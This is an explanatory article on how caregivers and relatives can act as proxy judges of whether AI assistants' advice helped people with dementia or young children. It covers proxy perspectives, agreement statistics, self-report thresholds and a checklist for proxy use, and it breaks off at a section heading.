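# Family members and caregivers as proxy judges of AI help

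## What a caregiver is asked to judge

A proxy answers questions about another person on that person's behalf. Doctors and researchers use proxies when dementia, severe illness or young age makes it hard for patients to describe their own health, and most of the evidence on how well proxies judge comes from that work. People with dementia, young children and very ill patients now also get advice from AI assistants, and some of these recipients (the people the advice is meant to help) cannot say afterwards whether it helped. The natural person to ask is then a caregiver, meaning a parent or other relative, a friend, or a paid worker who looks after the recipient.

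### The missed pill

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman with moderate dementia lives alone and takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease, every night at ten. At eight one morning she finds last night's tablet still in its box and asks her voice assistant what to do. The assistant tells her to skip it and take the next tablet at bedtime. Four days later a researcher asks her daughter, who visits twice a week, whether the assistant helped.

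People with dementia do want this sort of support. *Cognitive Reablement Using Digital Voice Assistants for People Living With Dementia* describes a study in which researchers and intended users planned uses of voice assistants together. One participant valued reminders because a missed dose could bring on a seizure. Another wanted each reminder to say exactly which tablets to take and how many.

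"Did it help?" contains at least five questions, and the daughter is not equally placed to answer them.

| Question | What the daughter could know | What she would need |
|---|---|---|
| Was the advice correct? | Little, unless she knows the drug | The assistant's exact words, and a pharmacist or official guidance to check them against |
| Did her mother understand it? | Something, if she was there | Hearing her mother repeat the advice in her own words soon afterwards |
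| Did her mother act on it? | A fair amount | Watching her, or counting the tablets |
| Was her mother's need met? | Often a good deal, over several weeks | Knowing what her mother lacked that morning and what has happened since |
| How did her mother feel about it? | Only what her mother says or shows | Her mother's words, tone and face at the time |

Caregivers can find it hard to judge whether advice is correct, and a daughter who calls it good usually means that it sounded sensible. The NHS's *How and when to take donepezil* tells patients to skip a forgotten dose, take the next one at the normal time the next day and never take two to catch up. By that standard the assistant was right. HealthHub, a Singaporean health website, tells patients to take the forgotten dose when they remember it, unless more than half the time to the next dose has passed. At eight in the morning only ten of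 the twenty-four hours had passed, so a Singaporean pharmacist following that rule would have told her to take the tablet. Both sources rule out doubling up, which is the most important mistake to avoid because extra doses of donepezil can be dangerous. Even specialists have such rules reviewed. *Developing decision support algorithm for hypertension medications* describes a missed-dose program for blood pressure drugs whose developers asked 20 experts, 16 of them pharmacists, to review its safe time windows for older adults.

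A caregiver has little evidence afterwards of whether the person understood. Carers interviewed for *Dementia family carers' needs and wants for technological solutions* warned that a person with dementia might hear a recorded reminder, not know what to do about it and become distressed. "She said okay" is therefore weak evidence of understanding, but four days later the daughter may have nothing better.

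A caregiver judging action can count tablets, but the count is only partial evidence. A full compartment shows only that the tablet stayed there, and an empty one does not show who swallowed it, or when. Carers in the same interviews wanted confirmation that the person had finished a task such as taking medicine, and one needed to watch to make sure the person did not take the wrong pills. In *Use of dietary supplements by individuals with dementia*, a survey on vitamins and other supplements, several caregivers did not know whether the person they looked after took any.

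A log kept by the assistant doesn't close the gap either. *AI Caretaker* (Dhingra and Nichols, 2026) describes a prototype that listens to a person with mild dementia, records what they say about medicine and alerts a caregiver to emergencies. In a test, an investigator without dementia read out scripted lines. In some of them, the investigator claimed to have taken the medicine, then doubted it, then claimed it again. The system's average severity score, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose to 66.5 at the doubt and fell back to 0 at the second claim, although nothing had resolved the contradiction. The prototype ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. A newer one might keep track of the doubt, but it would still have only the person's word that they had swallowed the tablet.

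Her mother's need is probably what the daughter can judge best. A need is unmet if the recipient gets no help with it, or gets help that does not suit. If her mother leaves the tablet in the box twice a week, she lacks a routine that works, and correct advice each morning does not give her one. For people who often forget, the NHS suggests an alarm, or talking to a doctor, pharmacist or dementia support group. A daughter who fills the pillbox can see a pattern of missed doses that a researcher could not see from one exchange with the assistant.

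*Developing a proxy version of the Adult social care outcome toolkit (ASCOT)* describes work on a questionnaire about quality of life for people who receive social care. Care workers consulted during that work hesitated to say whether someone felt safe, but were more willing to say whether the person was safe.

### Four kinds of report and two points of view

Suppose the researcher wants to record how the morning went. If the mother answers for herself and nobody interprets what she says, that is a self-report. If somebody reads the question aloud to her or writes down her reply, it is an assisted self-report. The answer is no longer hers if the daughter interprets it, for example by saying "she means yes". An observer report covers only what a person can see or hear, such as that the tablet was in the box at eight and still there at six. "The assistant put her mind at rest" is a proxy report,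 because the daughter has inferred something about her mother's inner state and answered for her.

A proxy can give her own opinion or predict what the patient would say. *Informal carers' perception on perspective taking when reporting as proxies* (Dagne, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with pain. A caregiver takes the proxy-proxy perspective when she says how much pain she thinks the patient is in. She takes the proxy-patient perspective, which Dagne and colleagues call "proxy-person", when she predicts how much pain the patient would report if able to communicate. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration often use "proxy" to mean only someone who makes this prediction. Everyday questions seldom specify which perspective is wanted. A daughter who is asked "Did the assistant help your mother?" is invited to give her own opinion, but she may well answer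 with what she thinks her mother would say.

*Proxy Evaluation of Health-Related Quality of Life* (Pickard and Knight, 2005) defines two gaps in proxy ratings. Suppose a mother rates an AI assistant's help at 8 out of 10. Her daughter predicts that she would say 6, but the daughter's own rating is 3. The inter-rater gap is the difference between the mother's rating and the daughter's prediction, here 2 points, and it measures how well the daughter understands her mother's view. The intra-proxy gap is the difference between the daughter's prediction and her own rating, here 3 points. It may reflect information the mother lacks, for instance that the assistant has given her the same advice nine times this month, or it may equally reflect the daughter's worry or tiredness. The size of the gap doesn't show which, so somebody has to ask the daughter for her reasons.

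Once the mother can no longer answer, researchers can't measure the inter-rater gap, but they can still measure the intra-proxy gap by asking the daughter for both a prediction and an opinion. Egan (2019), in *Do Intra-Proxy Gaps Emerge When Family Caregivers Assess QOL From Different Perspectives?*, asked 36 dementia caregivers for both and found a gap in 11 of 13 areas of life.

Later writers use the terms more loosely. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024), a pooled analysis of 96 dementia studies, found that the choice of perspective shifts the ratings. It uses "inter-rater gap" to mean any difference between self-report and proxy report. By that definition, the difference between the daughter's own rating of 3 and her mother's rating of 8 is an inter-rater gap of 5 points, so the term no longer separates misreading from honest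 disagreement.

### Agreement is not accuracy

The recipient's own answer is almost the only standard for checking a caregiver's judgment of the recipient's feelings, but on matters of fact the recipient can be wrong. *Evaluating the quality of life of cancer patients* compared ratings by patients, relatives, physicians and nurses. When one of the four raters differed from the others by more than one response category, it was most often the patient. Six patients claimed a high level of physical fitness, while the relative, the physician and the nurse all put them at moderate to very light activity. The researchers thought the patients' answers more doubtful than the proxies', partly because research assistants had noticed suspect replies at the time. The proxies' agreement isn't proof, since they may all have relied on the same visible signs, but other people can observe fitness, so the researchers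 are probably right.

Agreement can also mislead. If the assistant had told the mother to take two tablets that night, she might have found the answer reassuring and her daughter might have found it sensible, so their ratings would match even though the advice could harm the mother. Dagne and colleagues also object that in advanced dementia, where proxies are needed most, there is often no self-report to compare with.

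Agreement is still what most studies measure, and they express it in three ways.

Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. If five mothers rate their assistants 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and their daughters rate the same assistants 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though each daughter's rating is two points lower than her mother's.

The standardized mean difference (SMD) is the gap between two average ratings divided by the spread of the ratings, so that researchers can compare questionnaires with different scales. If mothers average 7 and daughters 6, and ratings typically lie about 2 points from the average, the SMD is 0.5. Because the SMD compares averages, it can be small even when the two people in each pair disagree widely, if the disagreements cancel out across pairs. In *Do proxies reflect patients' health concerns about urinary incontinence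 and gait problems?*, proxies rated patients' physical health an average of 0.8 points lower than the patients did, but the average difference within a pair, ignoring direction, was 6.2 points.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how closely two raters' scores match. Engel and colleagues use common cut-offs: below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. The five pairs above, in which each daughter's score is exactly 2 points below her mother's, have an ICC of about 0.56 in the version that counts a constant gap as disagreement and 1 in the version that ignores it. Engel and colleagues could not sort their studies by version because the original papers gave too little detail.

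An ICC needs careful reading even when its version is known. In *Self and proxy symptom reporting in glioma patient-caregiver dyads*, a study of people with brain tumours, patients and caregivers gave the same average score for stomach and bowel symptoms, 0.63, but the ICC was only 0.20. Scores differed within pairs, though by less than the one point that the researchers treated as clinically important. When nearly everyone scores close to zero, small differences are enough to lower the ICC. A single pair can also lower it. In the incontinence and gait study, the ICC for fear of falling rose from 0.29 to 0.40 once the researchers left out one patient and their fiancé.

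For a daughter and her mother, agreement within pairs matters more than agreement between group averages. *Agreement between older adult patient and caregiver proxy symptom reports* found that the group averages were close, but 34 to 62% of individual pairs disagreed, depending on the scale. Limits of agreement show the spread of these differences directly, by giving the range that contains about 95% of the differences between two raters.

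### Help for the recipient and help for the caregiver

So far the daughter has been judging help that someone else received. Caregivers also use AI for themselves, and then "it helped" is a self-report. Reports on AI in dementia care can confuse these two kinds of judgment, because the caregiver answers in both cases and may use the same word.

Shi, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Caregiver Needs to AI Chatbot Design*, tested Carey, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that offers information and emotional support to people caring for someone with dementia. Sixteen caregivers, including three former caregivers, each had a one-hour video interview in which they chose from eight stressful situations and asked Carey about them. Twelve chose emotional distress, the most popular situation. Fifteen called Carey "helpful" or "very helpful" with mental health challenges related to caregiving,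 and the other would have preferred to speak to a human.

The figure of 15 out of 16 is therefore a loose measure of the caregivers' own state of mind. Shi and colleagues did not measure distress or burden before and after, and they warn that participants' trust grew in a setting guided by researchers. Some questions did concern the recipient. Eight caregivers chose the situation about disruptive behaviour, and one of them asked how to calm an aggressive recipient. Another found that Carey's advice matched what a support group had told her, which is at least a rough check on its correctness. But no recipient took part, so the study did not show whether the advice calmed anyone.

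Other studies mix the two kinds of help in a single answer. One of the 15 caregivers interviewed by Su, Chen and Karjalainen (2026), in *Digital Assistive Technology Acceptance and Use by Caregivers of Older Adults*, had set up medicine reminders on a voice assistant for her grandfather, and praised it because she no longer had to watch over him all the time. This benefits her, but it doesn't show whether he took the right tablets. Caregivers in the study also described the assistant's information about medicines as accurate, but Su and colleagues studied how useful the technology seemed to them, not how well it performed. In the pilot of *AI-Care* (2026), an assistant for coordinating care tasks, older adults with Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia rated it as trustworthy, competent and likable. The tasks were structured in advance, so the ratings provide little evidence about daily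 use, but they came from the people the assistant was built for.

*Quality of life in dementia* used the same 13 items to ask patients about themselves, caregivers about the patient, and caregivers about their own lives, which kept the answers separate. The daughter could likewise be asked two questions, which she may well answer differently: whether the assistant helped her mother on the morning of the missed pill, and whether having it in the kitchen has made her own week easier.

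## Finding out whether the recipient can answer

Before anyone asks the daughter about the missed pill, somebody should find out which questions her mother can answer herself. The same person may be able to answer one question but not the next, so a diagnosis of dementia or a child's age doesn't settle this. The mother may know that the assistant spoke too fast but not whether she took her tablet the following night, in which case only the second question needs a proxy.

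Whether people can answer for themselves depends a lot on the questionnaire. Lay, Crocker and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring older people's understanding of the QOL-ACC*, asked 44 residents of Australian care homes to think aloud while they answered six questions about their quality of life. Three coders marked the places where residents misunderstood a question, thought of the wrong period or ticked an answer that contradicted what they had just said. Lay and colleagues concluded that residents can complete this questionnaire reliably if they score above 17 on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short test of thinking and memory with a top score of 30. They cite a threshold of 23 for the EQ-5D-5L, a widely used health questionnaire with five questions, so a resident who scores 20 would count as able to answer the first questionnaire but not the second. Some questionnaires designed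 for dementia work with scores as low as 10 if an interviewer helps.

These thresholds are rough. Only six of the 44 residents had moderate impairment, and one of them had almost no trouble. Residents without any impairment also ticked answers that contradicted their own words. Lay and colleagues warn against assuming that people who score below 18 cannot answer.

### What people with dementia can rate

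Many people with mild to moderate dementia can rate their own quality of life. In *Factors Associated with Self and Informant Ratings of the Quality of Life*, 226 of 351 care-facility residents with dementia (64%) could do so, and their median MMSE score was 17. *Quantification of relevance of quality of life assessment* found that general cognitive decline did not make self-ratings less reliable or valid, although its decision rules were partly arbitrary. *Carers’ recognition of concurrent visual impairment in dementia* provides some outside confirmation on a matter that other people can partly observe. It reports good agreement between people with mild to moderate dementia and their carers about the person's eyesight problems.

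But completion rates vary widely. *Enhancing HRQoL assessment for economic evaluation in dementia populations* compares three studies that used the EQ-5D. People with dementia completed 80.7% and 83.8% of the questionnaires in two of them, but only 34.6% in the third. They most often left out the question about usual activities, followed by the one about anxiety and depression.

A completed form can still contain a doubtful answer. In *Generic quality of life assessment in dementia patients*, patients' ratings of their own lives did not differ with the severity of their dementia, while proxies' ratings of the same patients fell as it worsened. Perhaps quality of life depends mostly on things other than severity. Woods, Nelis and colleagues (2014) note in *What contributes to a good quality of life in early dementia?* that mood and relationships predict self-ratings and that cognitive impairment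 typically does not. Or perhaps patients become less aware of what they have lost. *Does awareness of condition help people with mild-to-moderate dementia to live well?* acknowledges that nobody can be certain what a good self-rating means when the person doesn't acknowledge significant symptoms. Yet some people with low awareness rated their lives worse than some with high awareness, so low awareness does not simply lead to good ratings. Low awareness probably matters less for "Did the reply calm you?" than for "Do you need reminders?", because only the second question requires the mother to judge her own memory.

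### From what age children can answer

Coombes, Bristowe and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing validity, reliability and participation in self-reported health outcome measurement for children*, reviewed 81 studies and concluded that children under five cannot reliably report on their own health. Children up to seven tend to think in either-or terms and need two answer options, while those over eight can use three.

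Children can answer for themselves at a younger age if an interviewer reads them the questions. According to *Psychometric evaluation of the EQ-5D-Y-3L in Ethiopian pediatric inpatients*, the user guide for the children's version of the EQ-5D limits self-report to ages 8 to 15 and specifies a proxy version for ages 4 to 7. In *The validity and reliability of the interviewer-administered EQ-5D-Y-3L*, Amien, Scott and Verstraete (2023) had interviewers read the questions to 388 South African children, 177 of them aged five to seven. The younger group took a median of 134 seconds, compared with 110 for the eight-to-ten-year-olds, and Amien and colleagues judged the younger children's answers acceptable. These children chose among three options, which suggests that the two-option rule is a cautious starting point.

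The younger children's answers about walking matched the researchers' own assessments moderately well, but their answers about feeling worried or sad showed no significant link with a separate mood questionnaire. More of the younger children reported problems with washing and dressing (55%, against 28% of the older ones), largely because five-year-olds need help with buttons and shoelaces. Their answers were truthful but reflected age more than illness. Amien and colleagues excluded children with cognitive impairment and asked about health rather than advice, so five-year-olds' opinions of an AI assistant still need to be tested separately.

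### The order of attempts

The steps below come mostly from research on health questionnaires, and applying them to AI advice is an extrapolation.

**The questioner should ask one short question soon after the help.** "Was that clear?" puts little strain on memory if it comes within minutes. Even the word "today" caused trouble in the Australian care homes, where some residents described what they were generally like instead. But an early answer cannot cover whether the advice worked. A tired or worried person may also say whatever ends the conversation, so the questioner should allow time for an answer. The voice assistant in *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues, 2025) was set to wait through up to five seconds of silence, and up to ten after questions that needed a longer description.

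**Simpler wording and answers can make questions easier.** *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia* (Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues, 2020) used four items in short, easy sentences to survey 382 people with dementia aged 75 and over. Amien and colleagues suggest giving young children fewer examples, since a long list is hard to keep in mind. The question must also apply to the person. One care-home resident who had no pain was asked how often her pain was well managed, and wanted to write "N/A". Simple answers give less detail, since a "yes" could mean that advice helped a little or a lot.

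**Offering pictures or speech can help.** Children's ratings are sounder on scales made of drawn faces than on plain lines or worded scales, according to Coombes and colleagues. But in several of the studies they reviewed, children reported more pain when the "no pain" face was smiling than when it was neutral. A smiling face could likewise lead people to report their mood when asked whether advice was clear. Spoken questions help people who struggle to read, provided the speech is slow enough. The developers of *AI-Care* split long replies into short segments because the synthetic voice otherwise read them too fast. Milte, Crocker and colleagues (2023), in *Feasibility of self-reported health related quality of life assessment with older people*, explored whether eye-tracking could identify people who cannot complete a questionnaire reliably. For a single question about a tablet, it is simpler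 to ask "What makes you say that?"

One check is to repeat the question. Amien and colleagues asked some of the children again after 48 hours and found fair to moderate consistency in both age groups. Someone with dementia may forget the whole event within two days, so repeating the question later in the same conversation is a fairer test. It is still a weak test, because someone who guesses between "yes" and "no" will give the same answer twice half the time, and someone who always says "yes" will always seem consistent. Reversing the question ("Was it confusing?") catches people who habitually say "yes", though one study in the review by Coombes and colleagues found that negative wording itself changes how children respond. A changed answer may also mean that the person has changed their mind.

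**Some recipients can answer if someone helps them.** Australian care homes must measure residents' quality of life. *Assessing the feasibility of measuring residents' quality of life* (Towers, Rand and colleagues, 2025) cites figures for early 2024, when 30% of residents answered by survey and another 55% in an interview with someone to assist them. But assistance can shift ratings, and a helper may steer the answer. In their own study of English care homes, Towers and colleagues therefore had staff tick what help each resident received with a single question: none, reading aloud, translation, talking it through, or someone answering for them. An answer given by someone else is a proxy report and belongs in a separate column.

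**An observer can record what they see.** *The validity of the Meaning in Life in Persons with Dementia Questionnaire* describes a study in which 52 people rated their own quality of life in interviews, while health professionals rated it for 71 others with severe impairment, based on their behaviour and visible emotions. Whoever is with the mother could note that she asked the same question again ten minutes later, or that she stopped pacing. She doesn't have to answer any questions for this, but a calm face may mean either that she is relieved or that she didn't take in the advice.

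**Proxies are best used as a last resort**, because caregivers' own circumstances affect their answers. *Challenges and Recommendations for Proxy Reporting in Aging Research* reports that highly stressed caregivers rate patients' health lower than the patients do, and that people who see themselves as good caregivers tend to give answers that confirm it. Without proxies, though, people with severe impairment would be missing from the data. *Improving the experience of dementia and enhancing active life* proposes collecting both ratings while the person can still answer, so that researchers can better interpret the caregiver's ratings once those are the only ones available. *Lessons Learned from Conducting Paired Cognitive Interview Studies* (Katz, Luck and Fulton, 2022), which covered ordinary American households, found that proxies did best on yes/no questions about easily observed behaviour.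 Their answers exactly matched the other person's 36 to 100% of the time on yes/no questions but only 21 to 30% of the time on questions that asked for a number, partly because yes/no answers are more likely to match by chance.

### The ISOQOL checklist

A researcher who uses a proxy should be able to explain why, and what the proxy did. In 2023 the Proxy Task Force of the International Society for Quality of Life Research (ISOQOL) published a checklist for this purpose for studies of adults. The task force drew on 39 sources, including regulators' guidance and manuals for individual questionnaires.

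| Stage | What researchers decide and record | Applied to the missed pill |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Why and when a proxy may answer, who qualifies, which topics the proxy covers and whether judgments are allowed; evidence that the questionnaire works with proxies; the same proxy throughout, if possible | The daughter answers only what her mother could not, and nobody swaps in a neighbour the following month |
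| Data collection | Which perspective the proxy takes, with instructions placed before the question | "Tell us what you think yourself" or "Tell us what your mother would say" |
| Analysis | When a proxy's answer may replace a missing self-report, whether to adjust for it, and whether results hold without proxies | The study compares its results with and without the daughters' answers |
| Interpretation and reporting | Who answered, on what and under which instructions; separate results for patients and proxies; how proxies may have affected the findings | The mother's "clear" and the daughter's "useful" appear in separate columns |

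Replacing a missing answer is risky. The manual for DEMQOL, a quality-of-life questionnaire for dementia, forbids researchers from filling gaps in patients' answers with scores from its proxy version.

The Task Force found large gaps in the existing guidance. Eight of the 39 sources did not mention proxies, and only 12 specified which perspective a proxy should take. The sources disagreed about who can be a proxy and what a proxy can report, and they did not consistently separate proxies from observers. Regulators discourage proxy reports, especially on inner states, but a researcher who followed that advice strictly could not record how people who cannot answer for themselves feel about their lives. The Task Force also left open whether researchers should need evidence that someone cannot self-report before they assume it, and whether the answer should depend on the topic. The order of attempts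 above assumes that both should be the case. Families also have reason to be cautious with the checklist, because it is meant for studies of groups, which can tolerate more error than a decision about one woman's assistant.

### Two studies that asked the users

Breithaupt and colleagues tested their voice assistant, built on Anthropic's now superseded Claude 3.5, with patients at an American clinic who had suspected dementia. It interviewed them about their symptoms but gave no advice, so they could judge the conversation but not whether it led to any help. The researchers dropped the first five interviews after rewriting the questions and analysed the next 30. Those patients were 72 years old on average, and 18 of them brought an informant, usually a spouse or adult child. Nineteen patients rated six things on a five-point scale: ease of use, clarity of the questions, enjoyment, help in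 describing symptoms, the time it took and overall satisfaction. Most ratings were positive, but a few were strongly negative about the help in describing symptoms and the time it took.

Politeness could explain part of this result. A member of the research team watched from the side of the room, and patients who volunteer for research may be unusually tolerant. The other 11 ran short of time or did not reply to an email, so the result may leave out some of the least satisfied. Informants certainly held back. Some went along with the patient's account in front of the assistant and gave the clinician a different one later, and some told the team they hadn't wanted to upset the patient.

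Confusion is a less convincing explanation, at least for the patients who complained. One said the system had locked up twice. Another objected to getting two or three questions at once, and the researchers found that fault in the transcripts. In the 25 cases where the team could compare the assistant's interview with a specialist's, nobody clearly reported a symptom to the assistant and then denied it to the specialist. That counts against random answering, although informants contributed to both interviews.

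The pilot of *AI-Care* provides much less evidence. Four women with mild to moderate dementia, aged 84 on average, asked the assistant to create a to-do item, add an event to a calendar and check their allergy list. On scales from 1 to 5, they gave it average ratings of 4 for trustworthiness, 4.5 for competence, 4.5 for likability and 3 for seeming human. All four wanted it added to the caregiving platform they had already been using for four weeks. Their familiarity with the platform makes polite answers more likely, and with only four people, one generous rater can shift every average. One woman said she could see it was a computer and not a real person, so she evidently understood the question about seeming human, but her reply does not show what she meant by "trustworthy". If the women had also tried a version that put the event on the wrong day, their ratings would have shown whether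 they noticed.

### Comforting, clear and possibly wrong

Suppose the mother says that the assistant was kind and clear about the missed tablet, but that she can't tell whether it was right. Her report of how comfortable she felt can be accepted, because nobody else is better placed to know. Her report that the advice was clear should be checked by asking her to repeat it, since advice can seem clear to someone who has misunderstood it. A pharmacist, rather than her daughter, should judge whether the advice was right.

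Breithaupt and colleagues divided the work in a similar way. A neurologist and trained colleagues, rather than the patients, decided which symptoms each transcript showed. Patients who didn't recognise their hallucinations could deny having any while describing experiences that clearly were hallucinations, so their descriptions were still good evidence. The mother can likewise report what the assistant told her and what she then did, and leave the medical judgement to someone qualified.

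*AI-Care* takes some of the burden off the user by answering questions about medicines and allergies from records that a caregiver has already verified. It also logs every change it makes for the caregiver to review. Using verified records guards against invented answers but not against outdated records, and the user would find a wrong answer from an old medication list as clear and reassuring as a right one.

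The three results should therefore stay separate. If the mother gives the advice 9 out of 10 for comfort and the pharmacist finds it dangerous, an average would hide the danger. If the pharmacist approves the advice but it frightened the mother, the assistant needs to explain the same advice differently.

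## Wording the questions

If the mother can't say whether the assistant helped, the researcher asks her daughter, whose answer will depend partly on the wording of the question. "Was the assistant helpful?" doesn't tell the daughter whether to give her own view or her mother's, or what to judge. She may be thinking of how the assistant did that morning, of her mother's trouble with tablets in general, or of whether she likes having the device in the house. The evidence on wording comes from health and social care, where caregivers have long rated quality of life, needs and services, but none of these caregivers rated an AI assistant.

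### Whose view the caregiver gives

The instructions for the two perspectives differ by only a few words. In *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses*, Hutchinson, Khadka and colleagues (2024) gave family members two versions of the QOL-ACC, a six-question quality-of-life questionnaire for Australian care homes. Relatives mark the box that "best describes your relative/friend's quality of life TODAY" in the first version and the box that the resident "would choose" in the second. Other questionnaires use only one perspective. Caregivers give their own view on the family form of the QOL-AD, a questionnaire for Alzheimer's disease that usually has 13 items. On the proxy form of DEMQOL, they give the answer they think the person with dementia would give.

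The pooled analysis by Engel and colleagues is the broadest comparison of asking caregivers for their own opinion and asking them to predict the person's answer. It covers 635 comparisons of average self-ratings with average proxy ratings of the same people, taken from 96 dementia studies published between 1999 and 2023. Caregivers who gave their own opinion rated quality of life lower than the people themselves did, with a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.532 (95% confidence interval 0.456 to 0.609). Caregivers who predicted the person's answer also rated it lower, but the SMD was only 0.250 (0.116 to 0.384), and the two intervals do not overlap. On a ten-point scale where ratings typically lie two points from the average, these gaps would be about one point and half a point.

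The SMD was larger still, at 0.594, in the 18 studies that left the perspective unclear. Perhaps caregivers who get no instruction mostly give their own opinion. But most of the comparisons in these studies also used versions of the EQ-5D questionnaire, which could instead explain the larger SMD.

The gap also depends on how severe the dementia is. The table gives the SMD for each group, with the number of comparisons in brackets. A minus sign means that caregivers gave higher ratings than the people with dementia did.

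| Severity of dementia | Caregiver's own opinion | Caregiver's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.389 (26) | −0.085 (3) |
| Moderate | 0.736 (24) | −0.128 (2) |
| Severe | 1.277 (4) | 0.534 (1) |
| All comparisons | 0.532 (501) | 0.250 (62) |

When caregivers gave their own opinion, the gap between their ratings and patients' self-ratings more than tripled from mild to severe dementia. The wider gap alone does not show whose ratings changed, but *Generic quality of life assessment in dementia patients* found that only the proxies' ratings fell as dementia worsened. Caregivers' predictions of how patients would answer look much closer to the self-ratings, but there are only six such comparisons across the three severity groups, including just one for severe dementia. The confidence intervals for mild and moderate dementia both include zero.

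Engel and colleagues found that 98% of the variation between results for opinions, and 95% for predictions, went beyond chance, so the pooled averages are a poor guide to what any one study would find. The studies also mostly used different questionnaires for the two perspectives. Of the 501 comparisons based on caregivers' opinions, 478 used some form of the QOL-AD, while 36 of the 62 based on predictions used some form of DEMQOL. The questionnaires may therefore explain part of the difference between 0.532 and 0.250. On the standard QOL-AD alone, the average gap was practically the same, at 4.18 points with opinions and 4.30 with predictions, though only three studies supplied the predictions.

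Asking the same caregivers both questions is a fairer test, and Engel and colleagues found two studies that did so. In a 2012 study by Bosboom and colleagues, people with Alzheimer's disease rated their own quality of life at 34.7 on the QOL-AD. Their caregivers predicted 32.1 and gave 29.5 as their own opinion, so asking for a prediction cut the gap from 5.2 points to 2.6. In a 2016 nursing home study by Leontjevas and colleagues, residents' own answers to the EQ-5D gave a score of 0.609, compared with 0.555 for the proxies' predictions and 0.492 for the proxies' own opinions, so the gap again shrank by about half. On a simple scale from 0 to 100, however, the proxies came within one point of the residents' average whichever question they answered.

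These are all averages, and individual pairs agreed much less well. Engel and colleagues pooled 17 intraclass correlations (ICCs) from six studies and got 0.30, which is poor by the usual cut-offs. Agreement was slightly higher when caregivers predicted the recipient's answer than when they gave their own opinion (0.36 against 0.26), but the confidence intervals overlap. Asking for a prediction probably brings the caregivers' average closer to the recipients' own, but it does much less to make any one caregiver's answer match the recipient's.

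Hutchinson and colleagues' results show that relatives' predictions can agree better with residents' ratings within pairs without being closer on average. They recruited 63 residents from ten care homes in South Australia, 41 of them with mild to moderate cognitive impairment, and one family member for each. On a scale where 1 means full quality of life and 0 means a state no better than death, the residents rated themselves at 0.768 on average. The relatives' own opinions averaged 0.666 and their predictions of the residents' ratings averaged 0.642, so the predictions were, if anything, slightly further from the residents' average. Yet agreement within pairs was slightly higher for predictions (0.557) than for opinions (0.507), as measured by the concordance correlation coefficient, which is similar to the ICC.

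Both results can hold because the coefficient reflects both how closely the ratings rise and fall together and how far apart they lie. The plain correlation, worked back from the published averages and spreads, was about 0.55 for opinions and 0.64 for predictions. Relatives who were predicting seem to have been better at telling the happier residents from the unhappier ones, but to have placed all of them a little too low. With 63 pairs, either difference could be due to chance. Under both instructions, the limits of agreement spanned more than half of the questionnaire's scoring range. The study's text and its table give different figures for the six individual questions, so only the overall scores are safe to use.

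The choice of perspective matters when somebody combines self-reports with proxy reports. Australia plans to include residents' quality of life in public star ratings of care homes. A home with many residents who cannot answer could then look worse than another home because relatives give lower ratings. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest asking relatives to predict the residents' answers when combining the two kinds of answer into one figure. Their result for pairs supports this advice better than their result for averages, which a star rating would use. A developer would face the same problem when comparing an assistant for people with mild dementia, who mostly rate it themselves, with one for people with severe dementia, whose families rate it for them. Keeping the two kinds of answer separate is safer than relying on an instruction to make them equivalent.

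### How well relatives predict

From the proxy-patient perspective, the daughter has to predict someone else's answer, and research on medical decisions suggests how often such predictions are wrong. When patients near the end of life can no longer decide about treatment, doctors ask a surrogate, often the next of kin, to choose what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) pools 16 studies that compared patients' own preferences with their surrogates' predictions. Across 151 hypothetical scenarios and 19,526 paired responses from 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time.

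Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than others, and neither were those who had already discussed the patient's wishes with them. Random guessing between accepting and refusing a treatment would be right half the time, so 68% accuracy is a modest improvement.

The figure does not apply directly to a missed tablet. Few families have faced the choices in those scenarios, whereas the daughter has watched her mother deal with small annoyances for decades. However, she would be guessing her mother's reaction to a conversation that she, the daughter, did not hear. Nobody knows whether she would do better or worse than 68%, but the figure is a good reason not to treat her prediction as her mother's own answer.

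Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a group. If 16 of 100 daughters wrongly predict that their mothers found an answer clear, and another 16 wrongly predict that their mothers did not, the predicted number of mothers who found it clear will equal the actual number. Predictions can therefore help a developer compare two versions of an assistant across hundreds of recipients, but they are much less useful to a family deciding whether one woman should keep her assistant.

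All these figures also come from pairs in which the patient could still answer. Roydhouse, Gutman and colleagues (2018), in *Proxy and patient reports of health-related quality of life*, point out that most research on proxies in cancer uses such pairs, although in practice proxies answer when patients cannot. *Exploring the views of being a proxy* warns that these comparisons may not hold for people who cannot report for themselves. A daughter whose mother stopped expressing opinions two years ago has to predict her mother's answers from what she knew of her before then, and that may make her guess worse.

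*A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* describes a proposal by Rand and colleagues that proxies should first give their own opinion and then say how the person might respond. A daughter who has already said that she finds the assistant irritating may feel less need to say it again when she answers for her mother. The researcher also gets two separate answers instead of a blend. The proxy version of ASCOT, a questionnaire for people who receive social care, asks for both views.

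It is unclear whether this order works. All the relatives in Hutchinson and colleagues' study gave their own opinion first, and their predictions still fell well below the residents' ratings. Giving their own opinion first may even have lowered their predictions. Because nobody answered in the reverse order, the study can't show whether the order helped or harmed. A researcher with enough caregivers could test this by asking half of them for the prediction first.

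Engel and colleagues note that caregivers may also ignore the instruction, and they call for interviews to find out how often this happens. In the meantime, a researcher could follow up with "Was that your own view, or what your mother would say?" and record the reply.

Engel and colleagues recommend asking caregivers to predict the recipient's answer when the recipient's view matters, and to give their own opinion when the caregiver's view matters. Predictions are closer to self-report, but that does not make them better in general. A mother might call the assistant wonderful while leaving her pill in the box twice a week. A daughter who correctly predicted "wonderful" would not mention the missed pills, but she might well do so if asked for her own opinion. Her prediction is therefore more useful for a question about her mother's feelings, and her opinion for one about the pills.

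### Events, needs and overall satisfaction

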